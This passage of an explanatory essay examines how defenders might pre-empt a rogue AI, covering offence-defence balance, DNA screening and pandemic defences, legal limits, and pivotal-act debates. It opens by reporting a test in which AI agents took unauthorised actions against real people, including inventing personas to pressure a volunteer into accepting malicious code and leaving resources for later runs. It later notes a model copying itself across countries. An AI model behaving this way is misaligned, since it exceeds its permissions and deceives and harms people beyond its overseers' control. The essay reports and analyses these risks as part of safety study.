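AISI had a similar experience in July. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise it ran 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. Another risk appeared when one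 agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so resources passed between runs without anyone planning it.

These actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The institute found no resulting harm, but said the outcome in several cases had depended narrowly on human vigilance.

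AISI responded far faster than Anthropic, mainly because it was watching the traffic from its own machines. Anthropic discovered its incidents by reading its own records of what the models had done. If a rogue AI ran on rented or stolen computers, investigators would have neither that traffic nor those records, so they would have to rely on its victims and on the companies whose services it used. In these cases the website and the volunteer did stop an attack, but as far as Anthropic could establish, the organisations whose systems Claude entered had noticed nothing.

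## Where attack is easier than defence: weakest links and biological weapons

Stronger passwords might have stopped some of the AI agents that broke into companies in 2026, but other attacks have no such simple remedy. A small group might one day be able to make an airborne pathogen, and defenders would then have to protect billions of people from it. A rogue AI can choose how to attack, so pre-emption has to work against attacks like this too.

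### What the balance measures

The *offence–defence balance* describes how easy attacking is compared with defending. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spent $1 million, the ratio is three to one and the defender has the advantage.

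*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) extends the idea of an offence-defence balance to other conflicts, such as cyberattacks. It assesses the balance separately for each objective, form of conflict and set of actors, so a country that is hard to invade may still be easy to hack. AI could likewise favour defenders in one domain and attackers in another.

Defenders can still win in a domain that favours attack if they have enough resources. If benign systems have 99 times the resources of a rogue AI, they can mount a defence that takes up to 99 times the resources of the attack. Defending against a biological weapon may take a far higher multiple. To take invented numbers, protecting eight billion people at $10 each costs $80 billion, which is 80,000 times the cost of a $1 million attack. Defence is so much more expensive because defenders pay for every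 person they protect, while a pathogen copies itself at no further cost to the attacker.

### How more effort changes the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe wanted to know what happens to the balance when both sides invest more. One of their models covers the search for software flaws. A program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defenders find D, each searching at random. The attacker benefits only from flaws the defenders have missed, so the number it can expect to have is

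min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The table applies this to a program with 1,000 flaws when both sides find equally many.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90 |
| 250 | 188 |
| 500 | 250 |
| 750 | 188 |
| 900 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

Up to the halfway point, extra effort on both sides helps the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. After that, it helps the defenders, because they have found so many flaws that few remain for the attacker alone to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. It implies that AI tools that help both sides equally could make software less safe for a while and safer later.

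In the model, developers add no new flaws, and a flaw is harmless once defenders find it. But more than nine in ten of the verified flaws from Anthropic's project were still unfixed in late 2026, so real defenders would reach the safer part of the curve later than the table suggests. The greater overlap between similar AI tools would, however, help them.

Ground invasions follow a similar pattern in the second model. When both armies are small, the attacker can concentrate its troops at a gap in the defender's line. Larger armies leave fewer gaps, and the defender has the advantage wherever both sides are at full strength. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German plan of 1940 exploited the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, the defenders might have done better.

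Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- At any point that the defender fully protects, an attack achieves almost nothing.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully protect every point.
- At some lower level of investment, at least one point is weak enough for an attack to succeed.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it succeeds at one point or more, and otherwise fails.

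They doubt that missile defence meets the second condition. A ship's interceptors sometimes miss, and it can't fire enough of them to form a solid wall because they would get in each other's way. If each interceptor destroys its target 90% of the time and every missile that gets through hits, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce an average of one hit, while a hundred against a hundred produce ten. In that case, extra spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

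Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. Whether biology meets their conditions seems to depend on what the defenders try to protect against. If they need a separate vaccine for every possible pathogen, they can never prepare for all of them, and the problem resembles missile defence. But pathogens spread between people in only a few ways. Cleaning the air in shared buildings makes infection harder for every airborne pathogen, including new ones, so near-full protection is at least conceivable.

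### Openings nobody benign can take

Benign systems can occupy a job or a server because their operators have a use for it. An opportunity to release a plague or wreck a power grid has no benign use, so defenders can't occupy it and can only close it or match it. For a plague, they can close it by keeping the necessary materials away from attackers, or match it by making people harder to infect.

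A reader who replied to Christiano's post gave three reasons why benign systems might leave free energy unconsumed. Two concern how far people trust AI systems and what laws and norms allow. The third is that attack may be easier than defence. The reader's extreme example was an AI that removes all the oxygen from the atmosphere. No human wants that outcome, so benign systems would be trying to prevent it while the attacker tried to cause it, and the two problems need not be equally hard. Destroying a power grid may be much easier than protecting one, or much harder. The reader was unsure whether attack or defence is easier in any particular domain, but expected a rogue AI to attack where defenders were at the greatest disadvantage.

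Another reader thought such openings were plausibly the main disagreement between supporters of a pivotal act and supporters of gradual risk reduction. If defenders have no acceptable way to remove an opening, they have to prevent any equally capable misaligned AI from existing. This reader also pointed out that benign AI could greatly speed up research without making people much less vulnerable. In that case, a sudden disaster remains possible even if AI improves smoothly.

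A third reader was enthusiastic about making civilisation more secure, but had three worries. An intelligent adversary attacks the weakest link, so defenders have to strengthen many links before they are noticeably safer. Normal rivalry also prepares people for the wrong attacks. Great powers spy on one another, so they have reason to improve their computer security, but none of them wants to release a plague that kills everyone, so their rivalry doesn't necessarily produce good biological defences. An advanced economy may also be easier to disrupt than a simple one, because companies arrange their supply chains for efficiency in peacetime and keep little in reserve.

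This last worry applies to the defences too. If a country relies on vaccines or masks from a few distant factories, a pandemic that closes those factories also removes the protection. Local stocks would help, but companies earn little from goods stored until a disaster.

### Twenty domains

Some critics of pre-emption express the weakest-link worry as what they call the *single domain theorem*: the defence as a whole fails if an attacker can win in even one domain where winning is enough to take over.

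Suppose the defence holds with probability 95% in each of twenty domains, independently of the others. The probability that all twenty hold is 0.95^20, or 36%. To be 95% sure that they all hold, the defenders would need about 99.7% in each. Strengthening domains that are already strong achieves very little. If nineteen domains hold with probability 99.9% and one with probability 50%, the probability that all twenty hold is 49%, and making the nineteen perfect raises it only to 50%.

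These figures assume that the rogue AI attacks in every domain. If investigators shut it down after its first failed attack, the defence in the original example survives with probability 95%, compared with 86% if it makes all three attempts. Defenders therefore gain a lot from noticing failed attacks, even if they cannot strengthen any of their defences.

The domains may not be independent either. Close monitoring of computing power would make a rogue AI less dangerous in all of them, so the defences would tend to hold or fail together. In the extreme case, where either all twenty hold or none does, the chance that they all hold is 95% instead of 36%. The other 5% of cases would be worse, though, because a rogue AI that got past the shared defence would face no other defences.

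A single breach may also not be enough for a takeover. The theorem covers only domains in which a win is sufficient for one, which makes it true almost by definition. The disagreement is about which domains those are. Breaking into a bank is not sufficient. A biological attack also takes several steps, since a rogue AI would need money, materials and people or robots to do the laboratory work. If an attack has five steps and the defenders have an even chance of stopping each one, it succeeds only about 3% of the time. Several mediocre defences in a row can protect a domain better than one good defence.

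The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is some evidence that these steps are hard. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, recounts that it had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training, and that its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse. The cult tried several times to use chemical and biological weapons, killing dozens of people and affecting thousands, but never came close to its aim. Nielsen fears that advanced AI will give such groups the competence they have lacked.

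A successful plague might still not give a rogue AI control, because the AI depends on power stations and chip factories that people run. This dependence would not deter an AI that only wants to make threats or doesn't mind being destroyed. Biology remains the most plausible example of a domain that would be sufficient on its own, since a pathogen spreads without help once released.

### Screening DNA orders

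AI can help design a pathogen, but someone still has to make the physical DNA or RNA. Many laboratories buy these molecules from specialised companies. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that a company that screens its orders compares each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer is suspicious, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. Screening can therefore stop even a clever attacker who relies on a company to make the molecules.

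Screening of DNA orders began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private organisations took the first steps after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic material in 2002, and that screening software followed in the mid-2000s. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack writes from the point of view of a company that sells DNA. He says screening is expensive to run, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. A competitor that skips it may win the order, so he wants Congress to make screening compulsory.

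DNA supply is a weakest-link problem, because one careless supplier can undo the precautions of all the others. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34%, so American rules alone could not solve the problem.

The United States adopted stricter DNA screening rules on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, check their customers and report suspicious orders. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose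 funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories and companies. NTI points out that a supplier serving only them has little reason to pay for screening. A later administration could also revise the policy. A Senate bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening from gene synthesis providers in general, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers called for such legislation in an open letter, described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Foreign suppliers may follow even without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection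 point*, suggests that many would adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers, and notes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). That would still leave some weak suppliers, but it also wants policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that an attacker can't easily tell which ones they are. The attacker would then have to guess, and if suppliers report suspicious orders to the police, a wrong guess may get it caught before it can try another supplier. This secrecy makes a chain with a few weak links much safer than the single domain theorem suggests.

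In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but worried that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without assured funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University called screening necessary but only one measure among many. She wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural pandemics.

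### A gap that defenders found first

Screening software looks for sequences that resemble known threats. AI tools for designing proteins can produce a different sequence that may have the same function but that the software might not recognise. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, tested this with two colleagues. They used AI to write alternative genetic codes for a known toxin and sent them to four DNA synthesis companies. Nearly all the codes passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. When the three brought a paper about the test to a workshop that October, a biosecurity official from the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute it.

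The full study appeared two years later, in October 2025. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used open-source AI to create variants of dangerous proteins and tested whether screening systems would flag them. heise online's *Study* reports that they tested more than 75,000 variants on four systems. Thousands got through. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the companies to develop and install improved software, which detected far more of the variants that were likely to keep their harmful function.

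This is a good example of closing, because well-intentioned people found the weakness before anyone is known to have used it and told those who could fix it. The fix was easier to distribute than most software updates because a few suppliers of screening software had to act, instead of millions of computer owners. But the work took about two years, and during that time anyone could have used the same open-source design tools. An attacker as fast as a rogue AI may leave defenders far less time.

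The repair also does nothing about suppliers that don't screen, and screening still relies on comparison with known threats. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought that predicting dangerous proteins nobody has made yet would be a significant future challenge. Benign AI systems could help by working out what a sequence does instead of comparing it with known sequences. The same ability might help someone design a harmful protein, so developers would have reason to restrict access to it.

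### Choosing not to create the threat

Scientists have decided that the best defence against some threats is never to develop them. *Mirror bacteria* would be artificial organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Nobody has made one. Some scientists think that immune systems would fail to recognise them, so they could spread unchecked and drive many species to extinction. Nielsen reports that many of the researchers who had been working towards elements of mirror life joined a public warning, published in *Science* in December 2024, and gave up the work.

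Such an organism would be hard to defend against because defenders would have to protect crops and wild animals as well as people, and a vaccine for humans would not save the food supply. Prevention is much easier while nobody can yet make the organism, and the researchers gave up little by comparison. American policy has since moved in a similar direction on other research. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the director of the National Institutes of Health described a new policy as recognising that some research is too risky to pursue, including dangerous experiments that make pathogens more harmful.

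A rogue AI would ignore a moratorium, but it would have to do more of the work itself because scientists would not have developed the intermediate steps. How much protection this gives depends on how good the AI is at research. Nielsen expects sufficiently advanced AI to uncover dangerous technologies that people might have taken centuries to find, or never found. He discusses Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, that some cheap, easily made technology could destroy civilisation. Nobody knows of one yet, but Nielsen sees no reason why every attack should have an equally easy defence.

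He also doubts that people can keep relying on their usual approach of allowing innovation and fixing problems as they appear. This has worked for thousands of technologies, and he expects it to keep working in the short term. But it fails if a technology arrives suddenly and the first serious accident or attack leaves no chance to recover.

### Defences against any pathogen

If an attacker gets past screening and restrictions on research, defenders have to find the pathogen early, slow its spread and treat or vaccinate people. Several of the tools for this already exist, but few are widely used.

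| Defence | Cost | Readiness | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Suppliers pay, and some lose orders | In use, and needs regular updates | Voluntary for many suppliers; US rules for federally funded buyers from 2027 |
| Pathogen surveillance | High if laboratories sequence everything in a sample | Works for known viruses; early for unknown ones | Some cities and airports |
| Far-UVC light | Hundreds of dollars or more per lamp | Lamps on sale; long-term safety evidence incomplete | Rare |
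| Reusable respirators | Tens of dollars each | Mature | Common in some industries; small public stocks |
| Faster vaccines | Billions of dollars for a large programme | Proven for Covid-19; slower than the target | Depends on trials and factory capacity |

Surveillance programmes look for pathogens in sources such as sewage and aircraft waste water. Most test for particular viruses, which is cheap but misses anything new. Laboratories can instead sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for an unfamiliar organism that is becoming more common. This costs more because nearly all the material they sequence is harmless. Benign AI could make the analysis better and cheaper, but people would still have to collect the samples and run the sequencing machines.

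*Far-UVC* is ultraviolet light with a wavelength of around 222 nanometres. It kills microbes but hardly penetrates the outer layers of skin and eyes, so lamps could be used in occupied rooms. Eadie and colleagues (2022) continuously released bacteria into a room-sized chamber and found that far-UVC cut the number of live bacteria in the air by about 98%. A chamber is simpler than a school or a train, and the lamps also produce some ozone, which may require ventilation. Nobody has to identify the pathogen for the lamps to work, and buildings that already have them need no emergency delivery.

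Respirators also work when nobody has identified the pathogen. A disposable N95 mask must filter out at least 95% of test particles, and reusable models with replaceable filters can do better and last for months. Respirators are most valuable for people who keep water, electricity and food supplies running. Giving 50 million of these workers a $30 respirator would cost $1.5 billion, a small sum compared with the cost of a pandemic. The respirators have to be in the right places beforehand, though, because everyone will want them at once.

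Together, these measures can stop an outbreak even if each is imperfect. Suppose each infected person infects three others. If cleaner air alone prevents half of the infections, each person still infects 1.5 others and the outbreak grows. If masks alone prevent 40%, each person infects 1.8 others. Using both reduces the number to 0.9 (3 × 0.5 × 0.6), and the outbreak dies out, as the rogue AI's copies did in the depletion model.

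Vaccines take time to develop, and measures such as masks and clean air can slow a pathogen in the meantime. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and in early December, almost eleven months later, Britain authorised the first vaccine that had completed a large trial. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to shorten this to 100 days. Even that would be too slow against a fast pathogen. If 100 people are infected when the work starts and the number doubles every four days, there would be more than three billion cases by day 100, though the real number would be somewhat lower because the pathogen would run short of people to infect. If masks and clean air stretch the doubling time to 20 days, there would be about 3,200 cases.

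As with software flaws, AI mainly speeds up the first step. It can design a vaccine candidate quickly, but trials and manufacturing take up most of the remaining time. For biological defence, though, most of the physical work can be done in advance. Governments could install lamps, fill warehouses and build factories years before an attack, if they were willing to pay for protection that may never be needed.

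### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the best-known general argument for building such defences in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argued that technologies differ in whether they make attack or defence easier, and that people should deliberately speed up those that favour defence. He called this *d/acc*, or defensive acceleration. His examples include secure software, better ways to judge information, and protection against airborne disease.

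Buterin's reasons are partly political. Easy defence lets people protect themselves without submitting to a powerful authority, and he pointed to Switzerland as a place where mountains helped people govern themselves. If attack is easy, people have to rely on someone strong enough to watch and restrain everybody else, and Buterin distrusts plans that give one government or company that role. His proposal therefore has more in common with Christiano's many benign systems than with Yudkowsky's pivotal act.

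Many of these defences also pay for themselves. Clean air reduces ordinary colds and flu, so an employer might pay for it to cut sick leave. Such everyday benefits partly answer the worry that normal rivalry leaves biological defence underfunded, though they give little reason to fund a stockpile of respirators.

Deciding which technologies are defensive is harder. A better understanding of how viruses infect people helps vaccine designers but could also help an attacker, so speeding up biology as a whole might make both sides stronger. Better air cleaning and respirators would be of almost no use to someone who wants to spread disease, so it would be safer for benign AI to start with them than with research on pathogens.

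Buterin has since argued, in a reply to the scenario *AI 2027*, that defences would improve along with a misaligned AI. But he has also discussed, in a January 2025 essay, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency, to give people more time to prepare. He would turn to this measure if he became convinced that making developers and users legally liable for harm was not enough.

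## What law, trust and politics let a defending AI do

Only governments could order the emergency cut in computing power that Buterin discussed, because a private company could not lawfully switch off other people's computers. Many other ways of pre-empting a rogue AI also require somebody's permission, which the rogue AI doesn't need in order to attack. The reader who warned Christiano about attacks that are easier than defence also raised this problem. People may not trust benign systems enough to let them act, and some effective defences would break laws, cross borders or harm bystanders.

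### Withheld trust

A government might believe its AI system is benign and still not let it secure the country's nuclear weapons, let alone break into an enemy's or launch self-copying space probes that nobody can call back. Developers might not let it keep improving its own design. A rogue AI would presumably be willing to do all of these things.

This caution is sensible as long as nobody can confirm what a system's goals are, but it hampers the defenders more in some areas than in others. An AI could search a copy of the software that controls nuclear weapons for flaws, and engineers could check its fixes and install them by hand, so the AI would never touch the weapons. Self-improvement has no such workaround. If a rogue AI improves itself freely while people review every change to the benign systems, it may surpass them in every domain at once, and matching would then fail in all of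 them. The rogue AI might also hesitate to improve itself, though, because an improved successor might not share its goals.

### Forbidden defences

Some defences would be unacceptable even if people trusted the AI that proposed them. They might break laws, offend public opinion, need the agreement of implausibly many people, or require large sacrifices now for an uncertain benefit later. The reader imagined an attack with "grey goo", tiny machines much like Drexler's replicators that multiply by consuming their surroundings. The only workable defence might be other machines that also multiply in the wild, harming wildlife and crossing national borders, and the reader doubted that anyone would release them. The reader also thought that if there were a clever way to melt every GPU that isn't on an approved list, people wouldn't use it and probably wouldn't look for it.

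In the depletion model, outright prohibition leaves many more openings than slow approval. The benign systems could not remove 20% of the openings, and about 21% were left after six months. If human review halves the systems' speed, 30% are left (0.2 + 0.8/8), and the defenders can still catch up later. If the law instead forbids them to touch half of the removable openings, 61% are left (0.6 + 0.4/64), and more time hardly helps. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that defenders may gain more from permission to use one forbidden measure than from speeding up the permitted ones.

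### Five kinds of operator

The critics who formulated the single domain theorem expect legal limits on benign AI to be fairly firm, because its operators are liable for what it does. If the AI broke the law, the public would react, and the reaction would be stronger the more powerful the AI was. The critics can imagine a reaction so strong that the AI would have to take over the world to keep breaking the law even slightly. How much the law lets it do depends on who operates it.

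| Operator | What its AI could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Defend its clients' systems against clear attacks | Few powers outside those systems |
| Police force | Stop an AI that breaks the law | Can act only after an offence, and only in its own country |
| Army | Act against targets abroad | Must follow the law of war, usually cannot act against its own citizens, and may start a war |
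| Secret service | Act covertly, perhaps outside local law | Discovery may lead to conflict with another state |
| Sovereign | Carry out the functions of a state, or closely advise its leader, within the constitution | May need its own democratic mandate |

A police AI could do nothing about a system that gained power without breaking any law, for instance by manipulating voters. Most rogue AIs would probably commit a crime early on, because breaking into a computer is a crime. National borders seem a bigger obstacle in practice. In the test by Air and colleagues, a model copied itself across four countries in under three hours, so stopping every copy would have required quick cooperation between four police forces.

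The owner's consent also matters. A developer whose system has escaped will normally want others to stop it. But some owners may want their AI to take over because they think it would run the world better, and others may not believe it is dangerous. The critics think perhaps only a police AI could act in those cases, and only if the owner's system had broken the law.

Giving a benign AI to the government would let the AI do more, but would also increase the damage if it turned out to be misaligned. Legislators could instead relax the rules for all defenders. Critics warn that looser rules could themselves threaten people or make their lives worse, and would be hard to pass while the public knows little about the danger from misaligned AI.

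### Breaking into computers to protect them

Christiano's fallback, in which benign AIs compromise every vulnerable machine before a rogue AI can, would expose a private operator to lawsuits as well as prosecution. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from unauthorised access sue for compensation. An article in Lawfare points out that innocent people whom a defender hits by mistake could sue too. The risk of such mistakes is growing because attackers hide in cloud services, where many customers share the same computers. According to the article, even collecting information about attackers can expose a company to criminal charges and lawsuits.

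In August 2003, someone tried a version of the fallback without asking permission. A worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had already released a fix, but many owners had not installed it. About a week later, a second worm, Welchia, began entering computers through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's fix, and restarted the computer. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

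Welchia spread widely within days, but its copies overloaded networks with traffic as they searched for new computers to infect. It disrupted check-in at Air Canada and clogged an internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. In September the State Department had to shut down its visa screening system for several hours.

A modern AI could avoid flooding networks, but it could not know everything a computer's owner relies on. Nearly 5% of the open-source fixes examined in 2017 did other damage. At that rate, an AI that installed one fix on each of a million computers would cause problems for about 50,000 owners who had never agreed to the risk. Owners also can't easily tell a helpful intruder from a hostile one, so investigators would have to look into both, which might make a rogue AI harder to find.

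The FBI has entered private computers on a much smaller scale, with a court's permission. In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that many organisations use for email, and left behind *web shells*, small programs that let them back in. Microsoft published fixes on 2 March, but these did not remove existing web shells, and hundreds remained on American servers weeks later. In April a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to enter those servers without first asking their owners. Agents copied the web shells as evidence, then used each one to send its server a command to delete it. They did not fix the flaws or look for other malicious software, so unpatched servers remained vulnerable.

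In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted a malicious program called PlugX from 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The department blamed hackers working for the Chinese government. French police and the security company Sekoia had found a way to send the program a command to delete itself, and the FBI tested the command to check that it did nothing else. The FBI acted under nine warrants, the first dating from August 2024 and the last expiring on 3 January 2025.

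The FBI kept side effects low by doing very little to each computer. Courts could presumably authorise the same action on far more computers, but one operation relied on web shells the attackers had left behind, and the other on a program of theirs that would delete itself on command. A rogue AI is unlikely to leave such an easy way to remove its software. Since 2016, a single federal judge has been able to authorise remote searches of hacked computers across many districts, but only if criminals have already damaged those computers. These cases are therefore precedents for cleaning up after an intruder, not for securing vulnerable computers before an attack.

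Japan went further in May 2025, when its parliament passed an active cyber defence law. The law allows the police, and in serious cases the armed forces, to enter and disable servers that attackers are using, even abroad and before an attack has done serious damage. An independent body must approve each operation beforehand, except in emergencies. The government may also analyse technical data about internet traffic to and from other countries, but not the content of messages. The law shows that a democracy can authorise early action against an attacker's computers, but it was due to take full effect by 2027, so it provides less evidence about the scale or side effects of such action. It does not authorise officials to take over computers just because their owners have neglected an update.

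Defenders can get much of the benefit of Christiano's fallback with the owners' consent. Software companies already install updates automatically on many computers whose owners have accepted their terms, and internet providers can reserve the right in their contracts to disconnect customers with infected computers. As a last resort, a government could license defenders to repair neglected computers after warning the owner and waiting a set time. Some American policy writers have suggested a trial in which private firms would act against low-risk targets abroad, such as cryptocurrency scammers. The trial would give companies practice working under official supervision, but it would not give them power over bystanders' computers.

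### What the law gives defenders

Obeying the law also has advantages. The critics list money, staff, ways of reaching the public, credibility and cooperation from the authorities. A benign AI run by a government or a large company would have nearly all of these, but one run by a small safety organisation would have few. Defenders can also go to court, where a judge can freeze a bank account, seize a web address or order a cloud company to hand over its records, and a rogue AI cannot appear in court to object.

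These powers are most useful where a rogue AI depends on businesses that could refuse to serve it. If it rents computers or buys laboratory equipment, one police warning may cut off its supplies. The powers help less when it runs on stolen machines in a country that doesn't cooperate. The critics conclude that the attacker wins if it gains decisively more from breaking the law than defenders gain from obeying it.

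### Gradual protection or a pivotal act

Even with better laws and more trust, defenders in some offence-favoured domains could act only by doing something unacceptable or catastrophic. The reader who called such domains plausibly the main crux between a pivotal act and gradual protection also noted that pre-empting one of these openings might itself look a lot like a pivotal act. For instance, melting every unapproved GPU is almost exactly Yudkowsky's illustration of a pivotal act. In that case, supporters of gradual protection would have to leave the opening alone or adopt a plan they had rejected.

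Yudkowsky expects anything milder than a pivotal act to fail. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) is also pessimistic about milder measures. He expects benign systems to fail in many scenarios, partly because people won't trust them enough, and doubts that better cybersecurity or global coordination would solve the problem. The extreme measures he considers include forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, and defending the world with friendly systems that are not corrigible. Such a defender would not have to wait for permission, but nobody could correct it if its makers got its goals wrong.

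In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano objects to the power a pivotal act requires, because a developer that could restrict the world's computers by force could use the same force to impose a new world order. He thinks states would be right to fear such a developer. He also thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world covertly, and how strongly governments would respond. Christiano accepts that winning strict controls through ordinary politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

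Other states could not easily verify that a developer's AI was benign, or that it would stop after a single act. In a discussion of whether building AGI is an act of aggression, one participant expected countries to go to war at the first sign that a rival was about to use AGI, even if it was friendly. The same person suggested a gentler pivotal act, in which tiny guardian machines would disable any new misaligned AI and otherwise do nothing. But other countries would have to believe that the machines were limited in this way, and the machines would cross borders, as the defence against grey goo would.

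Christiano gives good reasons to think that a pivotal act could start a war, but they don't show that gradual protection can deal with the most dangerous vulnerabilities. Yudkowsky may be right that acceptable measures are too weak, but his drastic alternative isn't available if governments would attack any developer that prepared it.

### Pivotal processes

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity needs a large change of course but does not want a single institution to impose it. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, he argued that planning to shut down every other AGI project by force harms the institution that makes the plan. Critch (2022) gives some of the reasons in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. A laboratory that intends to burn other people's GPUs frightens its rivals into trying to act first. It also has to employ people willing to violate other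 companies' property and national borders. Its chief executive would have reason to worry that one of them might someday steal the AI and use it against the company.

Critch proposes a *pivotal process*, in which many states and companies each make part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to destroy the electronics of any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Several companies would design the devices and different countries would choose to install them, whereas one institution building the whole system would be a pivotal act. He does not claim that the process will succeed, but he thinks it is safer than a pivotal act because the world changes piece by piece and nobody has reason to fear a sudden seizure of power.

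Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that a vague proposal only sounds less frightening. His reply partly misses Critch's point, since Critch had asked readers to assume the immune system would work and to consider only who should build it. But a process that ends in force against countries that refuse loses much of the safety Critch claims for it.

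Readers also doubted the technology. One thought that an electromagnetic pulse of this kind would still require an explosive, so a false alarm would mean firing something like a missile, possibly at another country. If the system checked ten million computers a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would attack ten harmless computers every day. Another reader argued that software complex enough to recognise a rogue AI and accept regular updates could itself be hacked. The rogue AI could then suppress the alarm or send a false report that the pulse had fired.

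A less violent version would have cloud companies switch off suspicious machines. Mistakes would be reversible, and each company or country could act under its own law. But this approach would reach fewer machines, because a rogue AI could move to places where nobody would switch it off.

### Prevention by agreement

Governments could also agree to ban building the most dangerous systems. Yudkowsky has called for a multinational agreement to stop AGI development, enforced by air strikes on data centres that violate it. The participant who expected war over a friendly AGI thought this less radical than it sounds. They argued that if a misaligned AGI would destroy the world and a benign one would start a war, every country should already want neither to be built, and the agreement would only make that explicit.

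Christiano is less hopeful about a complete ban because it would require a kind of international cooperation that has often failed, even when the stakes were obvious and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. The critics add that benign AI does not remove the political obstacle. An AI that obeys the law can't block a dangerous project without enough public support, and a government with that support can already block the project before release. Benign systems could still help negotiate and enforce an agreement, as Christiano hopes.

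Inspectors could enforce a ban more easily if dangerous projects need a lot of computing power, because large data centres are hard to hide. But another participant in the same discussion estimated that somebody could train an AGI for $100,000 to $200,000 with moderately better methods, and for as little as $5,000 to $10,000 with very large improvements. This person withheld the analysis because it would have given readers too clear a plan, so readers cannot check the figures. If they are even roughly right, an agreement that covers only large data centres would miss many small projects. It could still slow the largest projects, which would probably reach dangerous abilities first.

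Less ambitious agreements would also help. Countries could promise to shut down escaped AI systems on their territory within hours of a request from abroad, which would address the problem of copies that cross borders. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime already requires its members to keep a 24-hour contact point for urgent requests, such as preserving computer evidence. Disabling a rogue AI would need broader powers and much faster decisions, but governments would not first have to agree on whether anyone should build AGI.

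## Whether the defenders have enough time

Defenders who have all the permission they need can still finish too late. They have to find an opening, build a remedy and install it everywhere the opening exists before a rogue AI or another attacker can exploit it. Pre-emption is therefore in time only if

T_find + T_build + T_install < L

where L is the lead time.

Suppose defenders have a four-month lead over attackers. They use a new AI model to search a web browser and find a serious flaw after one month. The developers write a fix in two weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to nearly all users in another two, so the defenders finish two months early. Now suppose the model finds a flaw in hospital equipment and the manufacturer fixes it just as quickly, but hospitals need six months to update their machines. The whole process takes seven and a half months, which leaves some machines vulnerable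 for up to three and a half months after attackers get the capability. Better AI alone would not solve this, because even if finding and fixing the flaw took no time, installation would still take two months longer than the lead.

### Gradual growth and sudden loss

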